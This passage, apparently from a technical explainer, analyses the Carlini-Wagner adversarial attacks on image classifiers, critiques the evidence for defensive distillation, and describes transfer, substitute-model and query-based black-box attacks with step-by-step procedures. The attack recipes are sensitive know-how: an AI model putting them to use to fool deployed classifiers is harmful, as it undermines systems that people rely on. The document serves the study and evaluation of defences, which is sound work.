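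The result for f₅ is harder to interpret. It uses a probability but almost matched f₆, so not every loss based on probabilities did badly. However, the paper gives f₅ as −log(2F(x′)_t − 2), which is undefined for ordinary probabilities because the number inside the logarithm is never positive. The simplest correction, −log(2F(x′)_t), equals the cross-entropy loss minus a constant, so it would have the same gradient as f₁ and should have given about the same distances as f₁.

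The printed f₁ also has the wrong sign, so minimising it would drive the image away from the target. The success of f₁ in the experiments suggests that the error is only in the printed formula, but it is unclear what the program computed for f₅. Carlini later used these seven formulas in *find bug in paper*, a test of whether language models can find the mistakes in a paper's equations.

The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less for the good penalties. With f₆, projected gradient descent gave mean distortions of 1.95, 3.41 and 5.89 for best-case, average-case and worst-case targets. The last two were slightly smaller than with the change of variables. Clipped gradient descent gave 2.18, 4.11 and 7.50, which were 12% to 24% larger than with the change of variables.

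For f₂, projected gradient descent raised the worst-case success rate from 18% to 53%, with a mean distance of 18.90. Turning every pixel of an MNIST image from black to white gives a distance of 28, so many of these adversarial examples probably looked little like the originals.

### The L0 attack

Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 distance directly. If a pixel's original value is 0.1, moving it from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the number of changed pixels the same, and the number falls only when the pixel returns to exactly 0.1. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner use the L2 attack to find pixels that the attacker can do without:

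1. Run the L2 attack, letting it change only the pixels that are still free. At first this is all of them.
2. Give each free pixel a score, the size of its change multiplied by the size of the gradient of f at that pixel. The score estimates how much the change helped to reach the target.
3. Return the pixel with the lowest score to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last adversarial example.

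For example, a pixel that changed by 0.5 and has a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.05, while one that changed by 0.2 and has a gradient of 2 scores 0.4. The attack freezes the first pixel because its score is lower, even though it changed more. When Carlini and Wagner scored pixels by the size of the change alone, the final examples had 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

The paper omits the absolute values from this score. A useful change lowers f, which makes the product of gradient and change negative, so choosing the lowest product would freeze the most useful pixel first. Carlini's program uses absolute values, which matches the paper's explanation. It can also freeze several pixels per round, while the paper describes freezing one. The most it can freeze in a round is about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels, which allows nine when all 784 pixels of an MNIST image differ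 from the original and two when 16 do.

Like JSMA, the L0 attack is greedy, but it shrinks the set of pixels it may change, whereas JSMA grows its set. The pixels still in the set can take any value, and the attack readjusts them after each removal. It never returns a removed pixel to the set, so it may miss a smaller set that would also work.

Rerunning the L2 attack from scratch after each removal would be slow, so each search starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the next one. The attack also replaces the binary search over c with a simpler rule that starts with a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles it after each failure until the search succeeds or c passes a fixed limit, such as 10¹⁰.

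The L0 attack relies on the L2 attack at every step, so a defence that stops the L2 attack also stops the L0 attack. Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to establish robustness to their L2 attack first, and expect a defence that stops it to stop the L∞ attack too. That is less certain, because the L∞ attack uses the same kind of penalty f but a different search.

### The L∞ attack

The L∞ distance has a gradient at most points, but it guides the search poorly because it involves only the pixel that has changed most. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, so the L∞ distance is 0.50. The distance gradient reduces only the first change, while the penalty f may increase the second. The second change is then the largest, and the next step reduces only that one. Carlini and Wagner found that the search oscillates in this way and makes almost no progress.

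They replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

(The paper's formula has δᵢ without the absolute value, but the L∞ distance treats increases and decreases alike.) Changes below τ add nothing to the penalty. With τ = 0.4, both pixel changes in the example exceed the threshold, so the gradient pushes both down together.

The threshold τ starts at 1, which allows any valid change. If the search finds a solution with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from that solution. It stops when some change remains above τ. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.16, the average distance on MNIST, takes about 17 reductions, and lowering it to 0.013, the average on CIFAR-10, takes about 41. The attack chooses c by the same doubling rule as the L0 attack.

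### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using the architecture from the original tests of distillation. They added iterative gradient sign, a refinement of FGSM by Kurakin and colleagues that takes many small steps and limits the total change to ε. Any attack could make as large a change as it needed. The mean distances were as follows, again with the success rate in brackets wherever it was below 100%:

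| Attack | MNIST best | MNIST average | MNIST worst | CIFAR-10 best | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | | | | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA on logits | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA on probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| **L2** | | | | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
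| DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
| **L∞** | | | | | | |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| FGSM | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The L0 attack changed between a sixth and a half as many pixels as the better version of JSMA. On the hardest MNIST targets, JSMA on the logits had to change 180 pixels on average. The limit in the original tests of distillation was 112, so many of these attempts would have counted as failures even on an undefended network.

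The comparison is harder for the colour images because JSMA counts colour values, whereas Carlini and Wagner normally count pixels. They say they relaxed their rule to make the comparison fair, but the table does not show which count each figure uses.

Measured by L2 distance, DeepFool's changes were 1.6 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST and five times as large on CIFAR-10. DeepFool makes one attempt per image, while the best-case Carlini-Wagner figure comes from nine, so the comparison is better evidence of which attack gives the tighter bound than of which uses computation more efficiently.

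The results for L∞ are much closer. Iterative gradient sign also succeeded on every image, and in five of the six columns its mean distance was 8% to 21% longer than the Carlini-Wagner attack's. In the sixth, the best case on CIFAR-10, its mean was 15% shorter, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. Both values are about two brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The Carlini-Wagner attack shrinks its threshold τ by 10% at a time, and these coarse steps may explain part of the difference. The result still contradicts the paper's claims that its attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones and find closer examples for every distance and dataset.

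The L2 figures also show that an attack can always succeed and still give a loose upper bound on the smallest change. In the comparison of penalties, f₆ with the change of variables reached the hardest MNIST target for every image at a mean distance of 6.03. The finished attack, which uses essentially the same penalty, had a mean of 2.60, less than half as large. Its use of several starting points may account for the improvement, but the paper does not explain it.

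Carlini and Wagner judged almost all of their L2 adversarial examples on MNIST visually indistinguishable from the originals. One of the few exceptions was a 7 that the network classified as a 6. The changes made by the L0 attack were noticeable.

Carlini and Wagner also repeated an experiment from the original JSMA paper that starts with an entirely black image and alters it to make the network classify it as each digit in turn. JSMA had produced recognisable images of 0, 2, 3 and 5. The new attacks fooled the network without producing any recognisable digits, so the shapes that JSMA drew had not been necessary.

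### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used Inception v3, a much larger network that someone else had already trained, and 1,000 images that it classified correctly. The mean distances were:

| Attack | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 0.91 | – | – |
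| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| FGSM (L∞) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign (L∞) | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

In this test, the L0 attack could give an ImageNet image a random wrong label by changing less than 0.5% of its 89,401 pixels. On MNIST, it needed to change about 2%.

The paper lists JSMA with a success rate of 0% on ImageNet because the attack takes too much computation to run. JSMA compares pairs of colour values, and an image of this size has about 36 billion pairs to check at every step. Carlini and Wagner report that JSMA's success falls sharply if it considers single values instead. They do not report testing their own repaired JSMA on ImageNet, though it had worked with single pixels on MNIST. Their L0 attack was the first published L0 attack to reach chosen targets on ImageNet, but the 0% does not show how close JSMA's examples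 would have been to the original images with enough computing time.

For L∞, the new attack has a clear advantage over iterative gradient sign only when the attack aims for a specific class. Iterative gradient sign then needed 1.7 times the new attack's distance for random targets and three times for the least likely ones, and it failed on 1% to 2% of these targets.

For untargeted attacks, all three methods needed a change of about 0.004, even FGSM, which calculates the gradient only once. This is one brightness step, the smallest possible difference between two distinct valid images.

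Carlini and Wagner also claim that they can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by the smallest step the file can store. The untargeted mean of 0.004 supports this for attacks that accept any wrong label. But the means of 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for least likely targets are about 1.5 and 2.5 brightness steps, so some changes must have been larger than one step.

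### What the search costs

The new attacks are much slower than most of the older ones. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L0 attack takes 2 to 10 times as long as a version of JSMA that they had made 50 times faster than the standard program. Their L2 and L∞ attacks take 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, and about 10 times as long as iterative gradient sign. They don't give exact times because some of their programs attack hundreds of images at once and others attack one at a time. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker to use.

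The amount of computation matters more to someone who needs many adversarial examples. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the L2 attack the state of the art for small changes but impractical for training a network on its own adversarial examples, and proposes a faster alternative.

Evaluators can also save time by weakening the attack. Carlini explains in his notes to the published code that changing each setting one way makes the attack stronger, and changing it the other way makes it faster. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a software library, includes a version of the L2 attack called *carlini wagner*. By default, it tries five values of c with at most 1,000 steps each. The maximum of 5,000 steps per run is one-fortieth of the number in the original comparison of penalties.

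The shorter runs probably lose little on an ordinary network, because Adam usually converged quickly. Trying only five values of c may matter more on a network with unusually large logits, where the right c can be a hundred times smaller than usual. A search that stops early may then return a larger change than necessary, or none at all, and the evaluator would still report it as a Carlini-Wagner attack.

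## What the minimal-perturbation attacks found on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, the temperature at which distillation had been most effective in the original experiments. They ran the same L0, L2 and L∞ attacks on these networks as on undefended ones. All three attacks succeeded on every image, for every method of choosing the target class.

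The 100% alone reveals little about the networks, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success "no matter how much change was required". An attack with no limit should always succeed, so the informative result is the size of the changes. These are the mean distances without distillation and then with it:

| Dataset and distance | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Increase, average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
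| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 | 19% |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 | 25% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.25 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 → 0.002 | 0.013 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.038 | 77% |

### Did distillation add "almost no value"?

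Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". In their summary, the L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse on distilled networks and the L∞ attack did about equally well.

This is a fair description of MNIST, where no mean distance rose by more than 25%, but it fits CIFAR-10 less well. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance rose by about 80% for random and hardest targets and more than doubled for the easiest. The mean L∞ distance rose by 77% for random targets and doubled for the hardest.

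The changes on CIFAR-10 were still small in absolute terms. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by about 0.011, or less than three brightness steps in an ordinary image file, compared with about one and a half steps without distillation. The mean L∞ distance for random targets was about six steps with distillation and about three without.

A fixed-budget test could still have made the difference look large. The mean perturbation for random targets is below the usual L2 budget of 0.5 without distillation and above it with distillation, so the success rate of a targeted attack would probably have dropped noticeably. The success rate of an untargeted attack would have dropped less, since the best-case mean on the distilled network was only 0.36.

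The gains are much smaller than those Papernot and colleagues had claimed for the defence. The best-case L0 distance estimates the same average minimal perturbation they reported, but with a stronger attack. On MNIST, their figures correspond to a rise from about 12 pixels to about 110, while the rise was from 8.5 to 10 with the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, they reported a rise from about 12 colour values to about 79. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed 7.4 pixels on the distilled network, which is at most about 22 colour values, since each pixel has three.

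"Almost no value" is therefore a reasonable assessment of the original claim, but the CIFAR-10 results are consistent with a modest real gain under L2 and L∞.

### What one pair of networks can settle

For each dataset, the table compares one ordinary network with one distilled network. A single distilled network with adversarial examples close to every image refutes the claim that distillation reliably moves them far away. But comparing one network of each kind isn't enough to measure a difference of 20% or even 80% between the two training methods, because networks trained the same way from different random starting values also have different decision boundaries. Attacking more images doesn't solve this problem, because they are all tested on the same two networks.

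Seventeen of the table's 18 comparisons show a larger distance after distillation, but these are not separate confirmations because they come from only two pairs of networks. If one distilled network happened to be slightly more robust than usual, all nine of its distances could rise.

The paper's first version gives some idea of how far such figures can move. It tested distillation only on MNIST, with random targets and a slightly different network architecture:

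| Distance | First version | Increase | Revised version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 22.3 → 31.4 | 41% | 16 → 19 | 19% |
| L2 | 1.51 → 1.84 | 22% | 1.76 → 2.2 | 25% |
| L∞ | 0.14 → 0.34 | 143% | 0.16 → 0.18 | 13% |

The undistilled network's distances differ by 14% to 28% between the versions, about as much as distillation changed the distances in the revised version. The L∞ result changed the most. In the first version, distillation more than doubled the distance, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that it had added "at least some security", but the increase almost disappeared when they repeated the test. The 77% increase on CIFAR-10 has not been retested, so it could be real or could shrink in the same way.

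The measured distances are also upper bounds on the true minimum. If the attack searched less efficiently on the distilled networks, whose logits are far larger, the measured distance would rise even if the minimum did not.

In the first version, Carlini and Wagner also compared the direction of the FGSM step with random directions. On undistilled networks, the FGSM direction often did 10 standard deviations better than the average random direction, but on a distilled network it did only one standard deviation better. The distilled network's gradient at the original image was therefore a poor guide to the nearest adversarial examples, though a search that recomputed the gradient at every step still found them. This helps explain FGSM's failure after they divided the logits by T. It is consistent with the distilled network's logits curving more sharply, but it doesn't explain why targeted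 FGSM worked for Ross and Doshi-Velez.

### The entry of 0.002

For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, unlike in the other results, the mean L∞ distance falls after distillation, from 0.0092 to 0.002. Taken at face value, this would mean that distillation made the network more than four times easier to attack.

The reported mean of 0.002 is almost certainly an error. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to whole brightness steps, so any image that changed at all changed by at least 1/255, or 0.0039. The mean could be as low as 0.002 only if about half the images needed no change. An image needs no change only if the network already misclassifies it, and the distilled CIFAR-10 networks in the original experiments misclassified about 19% of images.

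The L2 results also contradict the 0.002 figure. If none of an image's 3,072 values changes by more than 0.002, the L2 distance is at most 0.002 × √3072, or 0.11. The mean distance for the L2 attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change, was 0.36 even in the best case.

The first version of the paper has no results for distilled CIFAR-10 networks that would give the correct number. On the undistilled network, the best-case L∞ distance was about 70% of the average-case one. The same ratio would give about 0.016 for the distilled network, so a missing or misplaced digit is plausible.

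### Comparing 0.45% with 100%

According to the abstract of the paper's first version, the new attacks are 200 times as likely to succeed as earlier attacks on defensive distillation. That figure is 100% divided by the 0.5% from the original experiments, but the rates use different criteria for success. The original experiments counted only successes within JSMA's limit of 112 changed values, while Carlini and Wagner accepted changes of any size.

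A fair comparison requires the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack at the old limit of 112 pixels. The published means give a lower bound on that rate. For random targets on the distilled MNIST network, the attack changed 19 pixels on average. If more than about 17% of attempts had needed over 112 pixels, those attempts alone would have pushed the mean above 19, so at least 83% succeeded within the limit. For the hardest target, the mean was 36 pixels, so by the same reasoning the attack succeeded within the limit for at least 68% of images.

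These limits assume the least favourable spread of distances. The first version of the paper allows a tighter limit because it gives a standard deviation of 12.1 pixels around its mean of 31.4. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean, at least 97% of the attempts were within 112 pixels.

The choice of targets has little effect on the comparison. Papernot and colleagues attacked all nine wrong labels for each image, and attacking one of them at random for each image estimates the same average.

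On MNIST, then, the comparable success rates are 0.45% and at least 83%, with the second probably well over 90%. Carlini and Wagner ran the repaired JSMA under the old limit, which allows a direct comparison, and it succeeded in 96.4% of attempts.

For CIFAR-10, the original limit was on the number of colour values an attack could change, and each pixel has three. The L0 attack changed 15 pixels on average for random targets, or at most 45 colour values, so it must have stayed within the limit in at least 59% of attempts. JSMA had succeeded in 5.11% of attempts.

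### The effect of temperature

In the original experiments, JSMA succeeded less often on MNIST as the distillation temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment, training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacking them with JSMA and their own L2 attack.

JSMA's success rate again dropped rapidly. The mean L2 distance to an adversarial example with a random target had almost no linear correlation with the distillation temperature (a coefficient of −0.05).

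Carlini and Wagner found that as the distillation temperature rose, JSMA failed more often but the L2 attack did not need larger changes. This is the most direct evidence that the temperature increased gradient masking and not robustness. If training at a higher temperature had moved adversarial examples farther from the images, the L2 attack should have needed larger changes too. Gradient masking predicts this pattern because larger logits make the softmax gradients vanish but do not stop an attack that uses differences between logits.

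The experiment also avoids some weaknesses of the comparison at T = 100. It uses networks trained at many temperatures, so one unusual network has less influence. Every network was distilled, so the training procedure differs only in T.

However, JSMA and the L2 attack measure change differently, so a higher temperature could in principle protect against changes to a few pixels without affecting L2 distances. The L0 results rule out a large effect of this kind, because the L0 attack had to change only about three more pixels on the network distilled at T = 100 than on the ordinary one.

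A measured correlation near zero is better evidence against a strong trend than against a weak trend. With 20 networks, for example, a measured correlation of −0.05 would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.4.

The result makes it harder to credit the defence with the 25% increase in L2 distance on MNIST. If distance does not depend on temperature, a high temperature cannot have caused the increase. It could come from the soft labels, which had given little protection at T = 1 in the original tests, or from ordinary variation between networks. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10, where the increase was over three times as large, would show whether temperature matters for that dataset.

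### An independent test on three datasets

In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) tested distilled networks with several forms of JSMA. They trained networks at T = 1 and T = 100 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They attacked every test image that the network classified correctly and put no limit on the number of changes. For targeted attacks, they kept the target that needed the fewest steps.

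One of their new variants, maximal JSMA, considers every class at each step and can either brighten or darken a pair of values. The mean L0 distances were as follows, with the success rate in brackets wherever it was below 100%:

| Attack | MNIST, T = 1 | MNIST, T = 100 | Fashion-MNIST, T = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, T = 100 | CIFAR-10, T = 1 | CIFAR-10, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA on probabilities | 17.9 | 2.6 (0.1%) | 17.5 | 3.6 (2.6%) | 15.5 | 2.9 (4.5%) |
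| JSMA on logits | 52.0 | 37.1 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Maximal JSMA on logits | 15.3 | 14.7 | 22.0 (99.9%) | 28.0 (99.6%) | 25.7 | 27.1 |

The attack on probabilities reproduced the original result, succeeding on every image at T = 1 and on almost none at T = 100. The few successes at T = 100 needed about three changes, presumably because the attack worked only on images already close to a boundary.

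Wiyatno and Xu ran five attacks on the logits for each of the three datasets. The attacks succeeded on at least 95% of the images at both temperatures. The mean L0 distance was larger at T = 100 in eight of the 15 comparisons and smaller in seven, so the higher temperature did not consistently improve robustness.

These attacks were not adaptive. Wiyatno and Xu knew of the repaired JSMA but chose not to assume that the attacker knows which defence the model uses. Taking derivatives at the logits, as the original JSMA did in 2015, was enough.

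Wiyatno and Xu point out that this conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's finding that JSMA on the logits also fails on distilled networks. Wiyatno and Xu's choice of the easiest target may explain part of the conflict. JSMA stops when no pair of pixels passes its tests, and if that happens for one target, one of the other eight may still work. Testing a random target for each image would help settle this.

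The distilled networks also gave their wrong answers with far higher confidence. Wiyatno and Xu measured confidence by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 2.3 when ten classes are equally likely. For maximal JSMA on the logits, the average entropy on MNIST fell from 1.01 at T = 1 to 0.02 at T = 100. High confidence from a distilled network therefore does not rule out that an image is adversarial.

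### Text and radio signals

In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) distilled networks that sort news articles into four categories or film reviews into good and bad. Their attack inserts, replaces or deletes words, starting with the word that has the largest gradient. The replacements include synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one class.

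Distillation barely lowered the attack's success rate, which fell from 98.2% to between 97.2% and 98.1% on news articles and from 98.4% to between 96.1% and 97.4% on film reviews. The mean number of changes rose by 12% to 31%, while the median stayed at two for the articles and rose from three to four for the reviews.

The increase in the mean number of changes did not grow with the temperature either. For news articles, the distilled networks' mean was highest at T = 10 (4.47 changes) and lowest at T = 40 (3.94), compared with 3.52 for the ordinary network. Distillation also reduced accuracy on the reviews from 88.5% to between 78% and 82.5%.

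Soll and colleagues did not adapt the attack to distillation. They were surprised that it succeeded, because distillation had stopped attacks on images even at low temperatures. One possible reason is that the attack uses the gradient only to choose the order in which it tries the words, so it could still test replacements if the gradient vanished. The training also differed from the original defence. The first network trained in the usual way, and the second learned from a mixture of 90% soft labels and 10% ordinary ones. This may have produced smaller logits and less gradient masking.

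*Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion for wireless networks. Channel estimation is the task of working out how a radio signal changes on its way to the receiver. The study tested attacks including PGD, two other iterative gradient methods and a Carlini-Wagner attack, and reports that distillation "works pretty well against all types of adversarial attacks".

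These attacks are stronger than FGSM, but none was designed for this defence, so the test was not adaptive. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower success rate than the other three on the undefended model. It stops at the smallest change that meets its goal, while the others could use budgets as large as ε = 3, so it would score lower if success depends on how much the estimation error grows. Channel estimation predicts quantities rather than classes, so the explanation based on the softmax may not apply. A convincing test would extend the curve of error against perturbation size and check whether gradients on the distilled model still point towards larger errors.

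### Claims from 2024 and 2025

Favourable accounts of defensive distillation continued to appear after its inventors conceded, in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, that attackers could evade it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) calls the reduction in attack success from 95% to below 0.5% a "remarkable improvement" and attributes it to gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. Both figures come from the original tests with JSMA, and the smaller gradients reflect masking, not a more robust network.

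Two surveys of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are more cautious. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) warns that distilled models remain vulnerable to effective gradient attacks as well as to black-box and gradient-free ones. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that defensive distillation, which trains offline, adapts poorly to attacks that change while the system is running, generalises poorly because it depends on specific attack models, and does not correct value errors that build up over a series of decisions. Comparing distillation with adversarial training, the survey also warns that distillation may leave a model vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. The Carlini-Wagner attacks, which follow gradients at every step, show that gradient attacks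 can defeat it too.

Some recent experiments use the name defensive distillation for a different procedure. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a student project, Sarkar, Das and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNeXt-50 network on both the ordinary labels and the output probabilities of a larger ResNet-101. This is closer to Hinton and colleagues' original distillation than to the defence, which uses the same architecture for both networks. They attacked undefended networks with both FGSM and a Carlini-Wagner attack, but planned to test the distilled network only with FGSM, which is not an adaptive attack on distillation. They acknowledge that earlier work had found the defence ineffective against Carlini-Wagner attacks, so a good result against FGSM would be little evidence that it works.

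*A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) draws a more favourable conclusion from new measurements. It describes a smaller "student" network trained on 100 original samples using ART, a software library of attacks and defences. The distilled network resisted a range of attacks with a success rate of 71%, which the review presents as evidence of its effectiveness.

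In the review's example, an X-ray shows an avulsion fracture, in which a tendon or ligament pulls off a piece of bone. The original network labels the altered image a comminuted fracture, in which the bone breaks into several pieces, while the student network labels it correctly. This suggests that the attacks targeted the original network and that the student was then tested on the same altered images. If so, the 71% measures how often adversarial examples made for the original network failed to fool the student, and an attacker who targeted the student directly could succeed much more often.

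## Transfer and black-box attacks on distilled networks

An attacker can also fool a distilled network without using its gradients. The attacker can make adversarial examples on another model and rely on transfer, or send images to the distilled network and work only from the probabilities or labels it returns.

If a network had no adversarial examples within a given perturbation budget, every attack at that budget would fail, whatever the attacker knew. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so knowing more about the network never makes an attacker weaker. When a gradient-free attack finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed at the same budget, the gradient attack is at fault. A black-box attack's failure does not show that the network has no adversarial examples, because the attack may have lacked information.

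### Why the smallest changes transfer poorly

With a confidence margin κ of 0, a Carlini-Wagner attack searches for an image just across the target model's decision boundary. A second model trained for the same task has a similar but not identical boundary. If that boundary is slightly further away in the direction of the perturbation, the second model still labels the image correctly.

In the earlier example, the target's logit starts 5 behind and gains 4 per unit of L2 distance, so the smallest sufficient change has length 1.25. If a second model needs a change of 1.6 in the same direction, this example will not fool it. With κ = 3, the attack continues until the target leads by 3, which takes a length of (5 + 3)/4 = 2. The resulting image fools both models but is 60% further from the original than the smallest example.

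The attacker thus has to trade small changes against reliable transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that, on undefended MNIST networks, FGSM examples made on one network fooled another 22% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 85% of the time at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5 an attacker could in principle turn every pixel mid-grey, so the 85% figure means little for robustness. When the experimenters made JSMA continue after the label had changed, raising the share of changed pixels from 7.14% to 28.57% increased the average transfer rate from 14.70% to 55.53%.

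### High-confidence examples against a distilled network

Carlini and Wagner tested how the margin κ affects transfer on MNIST. They trained two undefended models, each on half of the training data, and made adversarial examples for one of them with κ between 0 and 40. The share that also fooled the other model rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20.

They then repeated the experiment with a second model distilled at T = 100. The examples transferred again, but the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. All the gradients in this attack came from an ordinary network, so distillation could not mask them.

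Masking cannot explain the higher κ either, because transfer depends only on the label the distilled network assigns to an image. The difference must come from the position of the decision boundaries. The distilled network's boundary may be further from the images, which would fit the 25% increase in mean L2 distance that Carlini and Wagner measured on MNIST. Or it may be just as close, but in directions that match the undefended model's less well because the distilled network was trained differently. That would make transferred examples less effective without making a direct attack harder. The transfer test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

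κ = 40 also does not mean twice the robustness of κ = 20, because κ measures a logit margin on the undefended model, not the distance between images. Carlini and Wagner do not report distances for the examples that transferred. The κ at which transfer reaches 100% depends on the few most resistant images, so it could double even if the κ needed for most images hardly changed.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that the designers of any new defence make high-confidence adversarial examples on an unsecured model and show that they do not transfer to the defended one. Otherwise, an attacker could attack the unsecured model and reuse the results. The test needs a limit on perturbation size, because a large enough value of the confidence parameter κ could turn the image into a different digit. A defence that passes may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples that do not fool the unsecured model.

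### Training a substitute on the network's labels

For the transfer test, Carlini and Wagner had MNIST training data and could build a similar model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who has no large training set and sees only the label that the target gives each image. Their attacker builds a substitute model as follows:

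1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit, and choose a network architecture that suits the task.
2. Ask the target model for the label of each image.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel by a step λ, in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for the assigned label.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

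In the fourth step, the attacker looks for images where the substitute's output changes quickly, since labels there give the most information about the target's boundaries. Random noise did not work as a source of new images. The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker can cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600 by generating new images from only a random sample of the set in later rounds.

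The experimenters first attacked an undefended digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them. They trained a substitute model, starting with 150 MNIST test images and using λ = 0.1. After six rounds the substitute was only 81.20% accurate, but 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on it with ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's model. When they started with 100 digits they had drawn themselves, the substitute was 67.00% accurate and 78.72% of the examples fooled MetaMind's model.

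A mediocre substitute can work because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. Two models whose gradients have the same signs would produce the same step, whatever their accuracy. On the MNIST test images, the substitutes' gradient signs were strongly correlated with those of a target model, and they agreed most often on the pixels near the centre, where the digits are.

To test distillation, the experimenters trained their own MNIST targets at T = 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to these networks, but succeeded at all three temperatures when they computed the step on a substitute. They report the success rates only as curves against ε, so the difference between the direct and indirect attacks is clearer than its exact size.

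Gradient masking predicts this contrast. The substitute learns only from the distilled network's labels, which do not change when the temperature is reset. It has ordinary logits and usable gradients, and the distilled network shares enough of its errors for adversarial examples crafted on the substitute to transfer.

The experimenters suggested that distillation reduces gradients only near the training images. Katzir and Elovici argue instead that it removes the gradient of the loss for every correctly classified input, whether or not the network trained on it. The original measurements fit their account better, since the gradients vanished for most of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, none of which the network had trained on. Katzir and Elovici add that the gradient remains for misclassified images, because the network's confidence in the wrong class makes the loss on the correct one large,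 but those images need no attack.

The substitute attack's success on distilled networks is more informative because the same attack could fail against another defence, training on FGSM examples. With ε = 0.3 in both training and attack, 1.31% of the transferred examples succeeded, compared with 0.91% of those made directly on the defended network. With ε = 0.15 in training and 0.3 in the attack, 38.54% of the transferred examples succeeded, compared with 10.12% of the direct ones, which suggests that the weaker training had partly masked the gradients.

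*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalises the finding, stating that a transfer attack can evade any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the model's errors in place. The attack needs a substitute model that makes similar errors, which is easier to obtain for MNIST digits than for more varied images.

### Querying the probabilities

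Some services return a probability for every class, which lets an attacker estimate gradients without a substitute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack in this way. The attacker evaluates the loss f at two nearby images on either side of x and estimates its slope in the direction v:

slope ≈ (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h

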